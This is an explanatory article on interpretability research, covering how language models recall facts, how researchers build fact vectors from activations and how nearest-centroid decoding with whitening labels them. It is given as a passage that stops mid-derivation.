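# Fact vectors and centroid decoding: reading factual associations from a language model's activations

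## How a language model answers a factual question

A fact vector is a list of numbers, taken from inside a language model while it processes text, that researchers believe carries a factual association, such as a person's country of citizenship. Centroid decoding labels such a vector by comparing it with averages of vectors whose meaning the researcher already knows and choosing the label of the nearest average. Neither phrase is an established term. Papers use the terms answer centroids, attribute directions or difference-in-means vectors, which refer to related but not identical things. All of these assume some account of how a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, gets from a question to an answer. Researchers worked out most of that account between 2022 and 2024, on models that are small by present standards, and parts of it are still disputed.

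Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked openly available models "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" The right answer is Argentina. Most papers, including *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), write such a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Aníbal Ponce, citizen of, Argentina). Many papers call the object the attribute.

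### From text to vectors and back

A tokenizer first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Names often take several tokens. GPT-2, for example, splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then looks up a vector for each token and works only with vectors from then on. Each vector has 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four models Rana studied, but vectors with two numbers are enough to show what one can do with them.

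Suppose every vector is a point on graph paper, with the first number counting steps to the right and the second counting steps up. Three questions about Argentines land at (4, 1), (5, 2) and (6, 3), and three about Chileans at (1, 4), (2, 5) and (3, 6). Averaging each coordinate separately gives a group average of (5, 2) for Argentina and (2, 5) for Chile. A new question lands at (4, 2). Its straight-line distance is 1 from the Argentine average and about 3.6 from the Chilean average, so Argentina is the better guess. A direction is an arrow that can start at any point. The arrow from the Chilean average to the Argentine one runs three steps right and three down, or (3, −3). The dot product scores a point against an arrow by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results. The new point scores 4×3 + 2×(−3) = 6, the Argentine average 9 and the Chilean average −9. Distance and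 dot product can disagree, since the point (10, 8) also scores 6 but lies far from both groups.

Inside the transformer each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. The vector at one position after one layer is called a state. In the notation of Meng and colleagues,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where *h* is the state at position *i* after layer *l*, *a* is the contribution of that layer's attention heads and *m* that of its MLP. Since layers only add, the final state is a sum of contributions from all the components, and one can ask how much each of them did for a given answer. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set this decomposition out in full.

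Only attention heads move information from one position to another. At a given position, a head computes weights only for that position and earlier ones. It multiplies the state at each of these positions by a fixed matrix and takes the weighted sum of the results. The MLP layer works on each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe the common view that this layer acts as a key-value memory. Each neuron has a key, which responds to some pattern in the incoming state, and a value, which is a vector. The stronger the response (a dot product passed through a nonlinear function), the more of the value the layer adds to the residual stream.

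The last step uses the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of each vector with the final state at the last position, converts the scores into probabilities, and produces a token. If "Argentina" takes more than one token, this step must produce the first one.

### The three-step account of recall

The question doesn't mention Argentina, so the network has to supply it somewhere between input and output. To find where models do this, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its states. Then they added noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In a third set of runs, they kept the noise but restored one state at a time from the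 normal run. Restoring the state at the subject's last token, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention outputs only 1.6. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also mattered, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how the information gets from the first of these places to the second. It used GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts for each, all of which the model completed correctly. The paper is dated now, but later work still starts from its three steps.

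The first step is enrichment, in which early layers add information associated with the subject to the state at the subject's last token. To measure this, Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding to that state long before the final layer (a method called the logit lens) and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Leaving out common words, they counted how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, and in the upper half of the network it was well above the share at other positions. For Joe Montana, the top tokens from GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". To find the source of this information, they set MLP or attention outputs to zero at the subject's last token across ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP outputs reduced the share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for the attention outputs.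 This is good evidence that MLP layers do the enriching, but weaker evidence about what they add, because a word can occur in a paragraph mentioning the subject without expressing a fact about it. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens from GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

In the second step, the relation reaches the last position. Geva and colleagues tested this with attention knockout, which stopped the heads at the last position from drawing on chosen earlier positions within a window of layers. Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which express the relation, reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject's tokens reduced it by up to 60%, with the largest drop at later layers. So the relation arrives before the subject's information, and this order held whether the prompt mentioned the subject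 at the start or later. The sizes of the drops are less reliable than the order, because blocking a prompt's first token disrupts the prediction whatever that token is. When the researchers left the first token unblocked, the 60% drop shrank to 40%. Information could also have reached the last position in layers outside the window.

The third step is extraction, in which attention heads at the last position pull the requested object out of the enriched subject. Geva and colleagues checked which token the combined output of each layer's heads favoured most at that position. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts and 76.7% of GPT-J's, this token was the model's eventual answer in at least one layer. Cutting the heads off from the subject's tokens lowered GPT-2's figure to 30.2%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so the heads did more than pass along the most prominent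 token. Extraction fell by up to half when the researchers gave the heads subject states from early layers, before enrichment was complete, which indicates that the third step depends on the first.

In the example, the state at "Ponce" gains a mixture of information about the man, and the state at the last position gains the information that the question is about citizenship. Attention heads in the upper layers then copy "Argentina" from "Ponce" to the last position. That test did not detect this copying step in about a third of GPT-2's prompts.

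### What later work confirmed and revised

The account of the extraction step has changed most. Geva and colleagues described the last position as using a query to retrieve the one right attribute from the subject. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) examined individual heads, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and found a cruder mechanism. Some heads draw on the subject and copy its attributes whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. One such head still raised the score of "basketball" when the prompt was "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads draw on the relation and raise the scores of many countries at once, largely regardless of the subject, and the MLP layers at the last position do much the same. A third group of heads draws on both. On this account, Argentina would win because it is the only candidate supported by both the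 subject and the relation, though most of the components could not have selected it alone. The study used a small set of handwritten prompts, and its preliminary results suggested that in larger models the heads that respond to the relation depend more on the subject.

MLP layers may also contribute more to extraction than Geva and colleagues found. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) confirmed that subject information flows to the last token mostly in later layers, but it found that MLP layers play a prominent role in producing the object in the multilingual models XGLM and EuroLLM.

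Findings about the enrichment step have replicated better in some model families than in others. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the older experiments on 17 models. In GPT models and most LLaMA models, the early MLP layers again mattered most at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers seemed to matter more. This second finding is less certain because it depends on the intervention. Restoring early attention outputs in Qwen-2.5-1.5B had a large effect, but corrupting the attention layers where the effect was most concentrated reduced it by only 8%, compared with 84% for the MLP layers. Choe and colleagues attribute the mismatch to information bypassing a corrupted attention layer, and when they zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers, attention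 did matter. Qwen models probably use both attention and MLP layers for enrichment.

A language model appears to enrich the subject's state in more than one block of layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports redundancy among the layers that process the subject's tokens, and suggests that computing an attribute takes several transformations of the subject's state.

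GPT-2 and GPT-J, the models in the old experiments, only continue text, whereas Rana's models were further trained to follow instructions. This difference seems to have little effect on where facts show up. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared the plain and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using a variant of the restoration experiment on statements about cities, and found nearly identical locations.

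### Two places to look

To read a fact from a model's states, researchers must choose a token position. The experiments above show why they usually choose the last token of the subject or the last token of the prompt.

The subject's last token is the first position at which the whole name is available, so the state at "Aníbal" contains no information from "Ponce". Geva and colleagues tested the importance of this token in GPT-2 by cutting the prompt's last position off from all but one of the subject's tokens. The prediction typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability when the subject's last token was among those cut off. It usually survived when that token was the one left open. The state at the subject's last token may hold Ponce's country, his profession and much else, mixed together. In a prompt like "Beats Music is owned by", this state cannot depend on the relation, because the relation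 comes later. In Rana's question, however, "What country is" comes before the name, so the state at "Ponce" could already be weighted towards countries.

The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last position of the prompt. In a chat format, this position is normally part of the formatting that introduces the reply, so any information it holds about Ponce has come from earlier positions. It holds very little in early layers. Rana found that the answer becomes widely readable there at layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, and between 62% and 71% of the way through the network in the other three models.

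The activations at the last position also carry information about the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained a simple classifier on the contributions of individual attention heads just before the model wrote the object, to tell which of five relations the text expressed. With five examples of each relation, the classifier was right about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they kept only what the heads had drawn from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%, so most of the information about the relation comes from the rest of the text.

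At the subject's last token, a vector for Argentina would therefore be one association among many, possibly present whatever the question goes on to ask. Late in the network at the last position, such a vector is more likely to represent the answer the model is about to give. It may still represent something else, because heads like the one that promoted "basketball" also carry attributes to the last position that the question didn't ask for.

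### Weights, activations and the word "stored"

Weights are the numbers set by training: the token vectors, the matrices inside heads and MLP layers, and the unembedding. They are the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt using those weights. All the states described so far are activations, so the model recomputes the state at "Ponce" each time it is asked the question about Ponce.

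Only a model's weights can keep a fact from one prompt to the next. Fact vectors come from activations, so finding one does not by itself locate a fact stored in the weights. If a prompt says that an invented person is a citizen of Chile and then asks for that person's country, the activation at the last position can encode Chile even though the weights never stored that fact.

Studies differ on which weights store the facts. Meng and colleagues argued for MLP layers in the middle of the network, and supported this by editing the weights of one such layer so that the model gave a new object. Geva and colleagues found part of the mapping in attention heads. In 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2's heads extracted the answer, and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the weights of some head alone linked a token of the subject to the answer, as with "iPod" and "Apple". In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*,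 Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) showed that token vectors can also hold facts. They trained a single-layer transformer on random pairings of subjects and attributes. Each subject's vector came to contain a sum of its attributes' vectors, and the MLP only selected the attribute that matched the relation. The MLP had not memorized particular facts, since when they froze it and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, it handled entirely new pairings without further training. Because this was a toy model with made-up facts, the result does not show how much of a large model's knowledge is stored in its token vectors.

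## What a fact vector is and how it is built

The closest term to a standard name for a fact vector is "fact encoding". *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2024) uses it for a vector that changes what a model writes about a person or thing when added to the model's activations at the name. Other papers build fact vectors differently, so two vectors that both seem to represent "Argentina" can encode different parts of a fact.

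### What the vector could stand for

The triple (Aníbal Ponce, citizen of, Argentina) again illustrates the different kinds of vector. A subject vector represents Ponce and changes if the question is about somebody else. An attribute vector represents being a citizen of Argentina and should be the same for every Argentine. An answer vector represents Argentina as an answer, so questions about people and questions about towns could share it. A relation vector represents "citizen of which country", whoever the person is. A vector for the whole association has to link Ponce to Argentina. Adding it should make the model answer "Argentina" when the question is about Ponce's citizenship and should not change its answers about other people.

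Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, make a similar division by comparing recall to a function in a computer program. In their account, the activations at the relation's tokens define the function, those at the subject's tokens are the input, and those at the object's tokens are the value it returns. Researchers have built relation vectors, which they call "function vectors". Adding the one for capitals to a model's activations on the prompt "England:" should make the model continue with "London". *Steering off Course* (2025) tested function vectors, the closely related task vectors, and another steering method on 36 models from 14 families, and found that performance varied widely between models.

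A truth direction, unlike a fact vector, separates the states of true statements from those of false ones, whatever the statements are about. "Aníbal Ponce was a citizen of Argentina" and "Zagreb is in Croatia" should therefore fall on the same side. A truth direction doesn't encode a country, so it could not answer the question about Ponce, though it might help to check an answer. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built such directions from simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. Their method, taking the difference between two averages, also produces fact vectors, which is one reason people confuse the two.

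### Single states and averages

The simplest fact vector is one state, which a researcher records at a chosen layer and position while the model processes a prompt *x*:

$$v = h(x)$$

This vector contains everything the model has computed at that position, and its effect in another prompt can be unexpected. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) used prompts that state several facts and then ask about one of them. When the vector for the question in one prompt was put into a second prompt with different facts, the model gave the second prompt's fact from the position the original question had asked about. So the vector carried something like the fact's position ("the third fact mentioned") and none of the content of the prompt it came from.

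With several prompts that share a label, such as the answer Argentina, one can take the average of their states instead:

$$\mu_{\text{Arg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i)$$

Rana's answer centroids are averages of this kind, over questions to which the model gives the same answer.

A made-up example shows what averaging does. Write each state as a sum,

$$h = b + r + s + a + \varepsilon$$

where *b* is an offset common to all the model's states, *r* comes from the relation, *s* from the subject and *a* from the answer, and ε is noise, meaning whatever is peculiar to the one prompt. A sum is a fair first approximation, given the additive recall that Chughtai and colleagues found, but nothing guarantees that a real state divides this neatly. Suppose that the five parts are at right angles to each other and have lengths of 50, 8, 5, 5 and 10.

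Averaging over 25 questions, each about the citizenship of a different Argentine, shrinks independent noise by the square root of the number of prompts, so its length falls from 10 to 10/√25 = 2. The subject parts shrink in the same way, from 5 to 1, if the 25 people have nothing else in common. If they are all writers, for example, the part they share as writers stays. Averaging over 25 rewordings of the question about Ponce would leave his whole subject part in place. The offset, the relation and the answer keep their full lengths however many prompts are added.

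The average is a poor vector for Argentina. We can measure this with cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The average has a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the answer part, because the offset is ten times as long as the answer part.

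### Subtracting what the prompts share

Mean-centring removes the offset. One averages the states for the label of interest, averages the states for a broad sample of text, and subtracts:

$$v = \mu_{\text{Arg}} - \mu_{\text{all}}$$

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, showed that the offset can hide differences between kinds of text. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations separately over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then used the logit lens to list the top tokens for each average. The top five were the same for all three genres and included "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the offset, the top tokens included "enchanted" and "mystical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

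The same subtraction improved a simple kind of function vector. At layer 15 of GPT-J, adding the plain average gave the right output in 29.2% of cases across six tasks, compared with 45.7% for the centred average. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English words into French, while tasks such as forming plurals improved only a little. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not seem to predict which layers would benefit.

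Jorgensen and colleagues justify the method with a sum of three terms: the shared offset, the feature they want, and noise that averages out. The sum has no separate term for a relation, so anything the target prompts have in common beyond what all text shares, including a relation, counts as part of the feature. This does little harm when the feature is a story genre but matters a great deal when it is a fact.

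In the example above, subtracting an average over general text removes the offset of 50 and leaves the relation (8), the answer (5) and a remainder of about 2. The resulting vector has a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the answer part and 0.8 with the relation part, so even if it were labelled "Argentina", it would mostly represent questions about citizenship.

A better comparison set consists of citizenship questions with other answers, spread over many countries. Its average contains the same relation part, so the subtraction removes that too, and the cosine similarity with the answer part rises to about 0.9. The general form is a difference between two class means,

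$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

where the plus marks prompts with the label and the minus marks prompts without it. Marks and Tegmark call a classifier that uses this vector a mass-mean probe, and other papers call the method difference-in-means. The choice of the second class still shapes the result. If all the comparison questions have the answer Chile, and there are again 25 of them, the difference points away from Chile as much as towards Argentina, with a cosine similarity of about 0.65 to Argentina's part and −0.65 to Chile's.

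### What a poor comparison leaves behind

Subtraction removes only what both averages contain. If the questions about Argentines begin with "What country is" and the comparison sentences are plain statements, averaging does not remove this difference in wording, and it ends up in the vector.

Stability across subjects does not prove that a vector carries meaning, because changing one word or punctuation mark can produce a very stable direction. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) provides an example. The study built a vector from list-style prompts to capture how context affects retrieval. For comparison, it built a second vector from a change of ending alone. This was the average difference, over 300 countries, between the model's states for "The value of [country] is" and its states for the same prompt with a semicolon in place of "is". The two vectors had cosine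 similarities of 0.83 to 0.90 at the three layers reported. Using people's names instead of countries did not measurably change the second vector's direction.

Pairing prompts is a good way to keep their context from affecting the vector. To build its symbol directions, *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (2026) puts a word such as "red" and the filler "unknown" into the same twelve contexts and averages the twelve differences in activations, which cancels out the contexts. One could build a country vector the same way from pairs of people with different citizenships, but any two people also differ in other ways, and only a large and varied set of pairs averages out those differences.

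Even careful pairing can fail, as research on truth directions shows. Marks and Tegmark recorded LLaMA-13B's layer 13 states at the full stop of each statement. True and false statements separated clearly within each list. But the direction from false to true for statements like "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" was almost at right angles to the direction for the same statements with "not" added. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were nearly opposite.

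Their preferred explanation is that each difference mixes truth with some other feature. Suppose truth is the arrow (1, 1), and another arrow, (−1, 1), marks how strongly the model associates the city with the country. Among plain statements, the true ones have the stronger association, so the difference between the averages is (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2). Among negated statements, the false ones have the stronger association, as in "Zagreb is not in Croatia", so the difference is (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). The two differences are at right angles even though both contain the same arrow for truth. Consistent with this, probes generalised better when the training data combined statements with their opposites. Some probes also generalised without opposites in their training data. Those trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations with at least 92% accuracy.

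The results don't rule out that the model represents the truth of different kinds of statement along different directions. Either way, a fact vector built from the difference between "Argentina" and "not Argentina" in one kind of prompt may include something that merely accompanies Argentina in those prompts, such as Spanish surnames.

Marks and Tegmark also explain why one might prefer a difference of means to logistic regression, a standard way of training a linear classifier. Logistic regression finds the boundary that best separates two groups. If a second feature overlaps with truth, that boundary tilts to avoid the overlap, and the classifier's direction tilts with it. The difference of means still points from one group's centre to the other's. Multiplying it by the inverse of the groups' covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, corrects for the groups' shape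 and makes it about as accurate as logistic regression on data like the training data. The uncorrected direction transferred better to other datasets. As a plain classifier, the difference of means is often second best. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for example, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine were the most accurate, and mass-mean probes did reasonably well.

### Vectors found by optimisation

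All the vectors so far are sums and differences of states that the model computed. One can also search for a vector that has the desired effect. The usual procedure starts from some vector δ, adds it to a state, measures how probable the model finds the target text, and adjusts δ in small steps to raise that probability:

$$v = \arg\min_{\delta}\; -\log p(\text{target} \mid \text{prompt},\, h + \delta)$$

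Meng and colleagues find a vector in a similar way before they write it into a model's weights.

In *Residual Vector-based Reconstruction as Long-Context Recall Regardless of Context Window Size*, Ryu, Piao and Kim (2026) optimise one vector per fact, leaving the model's weights unchanged, so that the model can use documents too long for it to read at once. The system selects sentences, such as one that places Sandra in the garden, and gives each a short prompt made up of "Recall the fact about", a name and a number. The vector starts at zero and acts on the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the name and number. For 40 steps, the optimisation gives the model the correct preceding words and adjusts the vector to make the next word more probable. The model then has to write the sentence without being given those words. If it fails, the optimisation runs for 20 more steps, using the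 model's own wording as the preceding text.

This comes closer than any other construction to a vector for a whole association, since the model writes out subject, relation and object from it. Phi-3.5-mini exactly reproduced 93.6% to 98.5% of short artificial entries, for stores of 128 to 4,096 facts. Accuracy on ordinary narrative sentences fell as the store grew, and one entry under the vague name "Duchy" yielded "a Norman, a Norman, a Norman". Scores for answering questions about documents of two million tokens were 50% to 80% on the simplest task, but they are based on three to five questions per model. Ryu and colleagues knew each sentence in advance and put it into the vector. This shows that a vector can hold a fact in a form the model can write out, but it is no evidence about how the model holds the facts it learned in training.

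Hernandez and colleagues optimise something more general. Their method, REMEDI, learns a single rule that turns a description of any attribute into a vector:

$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b$$

Here $h_{\text{attr}}$ is the average of the model's states over words such as "plays the oboe", $h_{\text{entity}}$ is the state at the last token of the name, and *z* replaces that state. Training sets only the matrix *W* and the vector *b* (not the offset of the earlier example). The training objective rewards continuations that fit the attribute, for instance that John went to work at the concert hall. When the aim is to replace a known fact, a second term penalises the old answer. A third term keeps the model's predictions for the words between the name and the answer close to the original ones, so that the rule can't force the same output everywhere.

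Because the rule is shared, the researchers could test it on facts it had not been trained on. GPT-J chose the right occupation out of 28 in 55% of cases after reading a sentence from a person's biography, and in 71% when REMEDI also inserted that sentence as a vector. Accuracy was 66% with the vector alone and 5% with neither the sentence nor the vector. On a set of false facts such as "Megan Rapinoe plays tennis", the vectors made the new object more probable than the old one 98.2% of the time, compared with 80.2% when the new fact was in the prompt. However, the vectors could also change other facts about the subject. When a vector encoded opera as Leonhard Euler's field, GPT-J wrote that he was born in Venice.

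### Why an optimised vector need not resemble a natural one

The search checks only the model's output, and many different vectors can produce the same output. In the graph-paper example, the Argentine average is (5, 2) and the Chilean average is (2, 5). Suppose that the later layers depend only on the first number and produce "Argentina" whenever it exceeds 3.5. A search that starts from a Chilean question at (2, 5) will then change only the first number. Adding (3, 0) gives (5, 5), and the model answers "Argentina", but no real question produces that point, and it is equally far from the two averages. Adding the difference of means, (3, −3), would have given the Argentine average. In a real model, the search can change thousands of coordinates, and the vector it finds may work through weights that have little influence in ordinary runs.

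Hernandez and colleagues roughly measured the resemblance. For a subject such as London Bridge, they computed one encoding for the true attribute (located in London) and one for a false one (located in Arizona). They then took the dot product of each with GPT-J's unaltered state. If the false attribute scored higher, they predicted that the model would get the fact wrong. The predictions correlated with the model's errors at 0.26, where 1 would be perfect. The same procedure on a GPT-J with random weights gave 0.09, and a classifier trained directly on the errors gave 0.93. So the encodings resemble the model's own states, though apparently not much. The test is indirect, because a model can hold the right attribute in its state and still write the wrong answer.

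Sometimes an optimised vector does look meaningful. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) is about models that learn information in fine-tuning and then apply it in tasks that never state it. On most datasets, a single trained vector did at least as well as the fine-tuning, and some of these vectors were close to recognisable words in the unembedding. The search doesn't ensure that a vector is meaningful, so a researcher has to check each one.

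### What each construction requires

| Construction | Material | Main assumption | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single state | One prompt, no labels | The fact dominates the state | As the model computed it |
| Mean | Many prompts with one label | Everything except the fact varies and cancels | As the model computed it |
| Mean-centred mean | The same, plus a broad sample of text | The broad average equals the unwanted part | Needs a multiplier for interventions |
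| Difference of class means | Two labelled sets of prompts | The sets differ only in the label | Needs a multiplier for interventions |
| Optimised vector | A target text and access to gradients | The right output implies the right content | Comes from the search |

Every method of building a fact vector also depends on a layer and a token position, which researchers usually choose by trial. Hernandez and colleagues changed layer 12 of GPT-J to insert occupations but layer 1 to replace well-known facts. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged over all positions in a text and then added the vector only at the last one. They multiplied genre vectors by 60 in layer 3 of GPT-2 Small but used a multiplier of 3 in layer 25 of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so a vector's length means little by itself.

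Using a vector as a direction also assumes that moving further along it always strengthens the same concept. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) argue that this overlooks concepts whose activations form curved or many-sided shapes. They describe the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B as many regions, each with its own centroid and pattern of variation around it. On this view, "Argentina" might be a region of activation space that no single direction leads to from every other point.

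### A comparison of the methods on concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of these constructions. It covered 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method used 144 example texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. The first test was detecting the concept in new texts, measured by AUROC, the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The second test was steering, which means adding the vector while the model answers an instruction. Another language model then gave each answer one rating from 0 to 2 that combined presence of the concept, relevance and fluency.

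| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained for both tests at once) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Vector optimised on the target texts | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large set of directions from activations without labels. The difference of means matched the best methods at detecting concepts and took almost no computation, but a simple instruction in the prompt steered the models far better. The linear probe detected concepts equally well but was less than half as good at steering as the difference of means, so a vector that identifies a concept well may be poor at producing it. Steering also depended on the layer, and in the larger model the score for the difference of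 means fell from 0.32 at layer 20 to 0.16 at layer 31. The directly optimised vector steered worst, even though it was trained to steer. It had to work on new instructions and keep the text relevant and fluent, whereas each vector of Ryu and colleagues has to reproduce one sentence after one fixed prompt.

The detection scores are probably inflated. GPT-4o mini wrote the training texts that contained the concept, while the Gemma models wrote those that did not, so the difference between the two averages could include differences in writing style. The test set included harder cases, such as texts that use a related word in another sense, but a classifier that only counted words still reached 0.914. No concept in the benchmark requires linking a subject to an object, so a vector could detect every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge without encoding the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco.

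## How centroid decoding reads a vector

Centroid decoding uses a technique that statisticians call nearest-centroid classification. *Native Language Identification using Stacked Generalization* (2017) includes it among several methods for guessing a writer's first language and cites work from 2002 for the technique.

*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (Cho, Sakai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to using the phrase "centroid decoding", in a diagram where centroids "decode" a model's final state. Its method uses plain distances to sort whole texts into categories such as positive and negative, with labels taken from the dataset. Rana instead reads the answers to factual questions, takes the labels from the model's own replies and rescales the axes before measuring distances.

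### The procedure

For factual questions, Rana's version runs as follows.

1. Choose a layer and a token position. Rana used the last position of the prompt and built a separate set of centroids for every layer.
2. Collect states and label them. The label is the answer the model gave, and replies that hedge, refuse or name two answers drop out.
3. Split the subjects into two halves, one for building centroids and one for testing.
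4. Average the training states for each answer. An answer gets a centroid only if the model gave it to at least five training questions about at least three subjects.
5. Rescale the axes of activation space (whitening).
6. Measure the distance from a new state to every centroid in the candidate list, and return the name of the nearest.
7. Compare that name with the model's answer for all the test subjects, and report the share that match.

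Step 6, in symbols, is

$$\hat{a}(h) = \arg\min_{a \in A} \lVert W(h - c_a) \rVert$$

where *A* is the candidate list, $c_a$ the centroid of answer *a* and *W* the whitening.

The training and test sets can't share subjects, because questions about the same person are near-copies of each other. If the plain question about Ponce were in the training set and a casual rewording of it in the test set, the test state could land near Argentina's centroid just because its near-copy helped place that centroid. With five training states, the near-copy would make up a fifth of the average.

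A researcher who tries every layer and reports the one that did best on the test questions can also inflate the score. Rana therefore looked for the layer at which answers become readable by splitting the training subjects in half again, building centroids from one half and scoring them on the other.

The score also depends on the candidate list. Random guessing is right about 4% of the time with 24 countries and 10% of the time with ten sports. Rana's list contains only answers of the same kind as the model's answer, so the decoder doesn't have to distinguish countries from languages.

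### Why the axes need rescaling

A few dimensions of the residual stream take much larger values than the rest, and in a plain distance they outweigh everything else. Two coordinates are enough to show the effect. Let answer A have its centroid at (1, 0) and answer B at (−1, 10). States that share an answer scatter around their centroid with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the first coordinate and 20 on the second. A new state lands at (0.9, 8). The plain distances are

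$$d_A = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 8^2} \approx 8.0, \qquad d_B = \sqrt{1.9^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8$$

so B wins. But a gap of 8 on the second coordinate means little when states with the same answer routinely differ by 20, while a gap of 1.9 on the first is nearly four times the usual scatter. Dividing each gap by the spread on its coordinate gives

$$d_A = \sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.45, \qquad d_B = \sqrt{3.8^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 3.8$$

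and A wins clearly.

In a real model the coordinates also vary together, so whitening first rotates the space to axes along which the states vary independently. Rana keeps the 128 axes with the most variance (out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B). He moves every variance 10% of the way towards the average, then divides each axis by its adjusted standard deviation. The adjustment keeps the division from greatly magnifying values on axes with hardly any variance. The decoder can't use information that a state carries only on the discarded axes.

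The example used the spread within each answer, whereas Rana measures the spread over all training states, which includes the gaps between the centroids. If A and B are equally common, the standard deviation of the first coordinate over all states is √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.1 instead of 0.5. The rescaled distances become 0.40 and 1.7, so A is still nearer, but by a smaller margin. When the data contain only two answers, both kinds of whitening always give the same result, provided they fully correct for how the coordinates vary together. With more answers, the results can differ because the spread over all states is inflated in the directions that separate the answers most, and whitening shrinks those directions.

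Cho and colleagues don't rescale. Marks and Tegmark correct their truth directions for covariance, using the spread within the groups of true and false statements. This kind of correction applies the same rescaling to every class, so it can't help when the states for one answer are tightly clustered and those for another are stretched along one direction.

### A linear classifier made from averages

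Although the procedure is about distances, it amounts to a linear classifier. Write *S* for the covariance matrix used in the whitening. The squared distance between a state *h* and a centroid *c* is then

$$(h-c)^\top S^{-1}(h-c) = h^\top S^{-1}h \;-\; 2\,h^\top S^{-1}c \;+\; c^\top S^{-1}c$$

The first term is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect which one is nearest. Dropping it and dividing the rest by −2 turns the smallest distance into the highest score:

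$$\text{score}(c) = h^\top S^{-1}c \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^\top S^{-1}c$$

This is a dot product of the state with a fixed weight vector, $S^{-1}c$, plus a constant that corrects for the centroid's size. In the example, *S* has the squared spreads 0.25 and 400 on its diagonal. A's weights are (4, 0) with a constant of −2, and B's are (−4, 0.025) with a constant of −2.125. The new state scores 1.6 for A and about −5.5 for B. Keeping only 128 axes restricts $S^{-1}$ to those axes but doesn't change the algebra.

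An ordinary linear probe has the same form, but it learns its weights by minimising errors on the training labels. Centroid decoding computes its weights directly from averages and a covariance matrix. This leaves less room for overfitting the training set, but a trained probe may separate answers that centroid decoding cannot.

The linear form also connects the method to the difference-in-means vectors of the previous section. Subtracting one candidate's score from another's gives

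$$\text{score}(c_A) - \text{score}(c_B) = \left(h - \frac{c_A + c_B}{2}\right)^{\!\top} S^{-1}\,(c_A - c_B)$$

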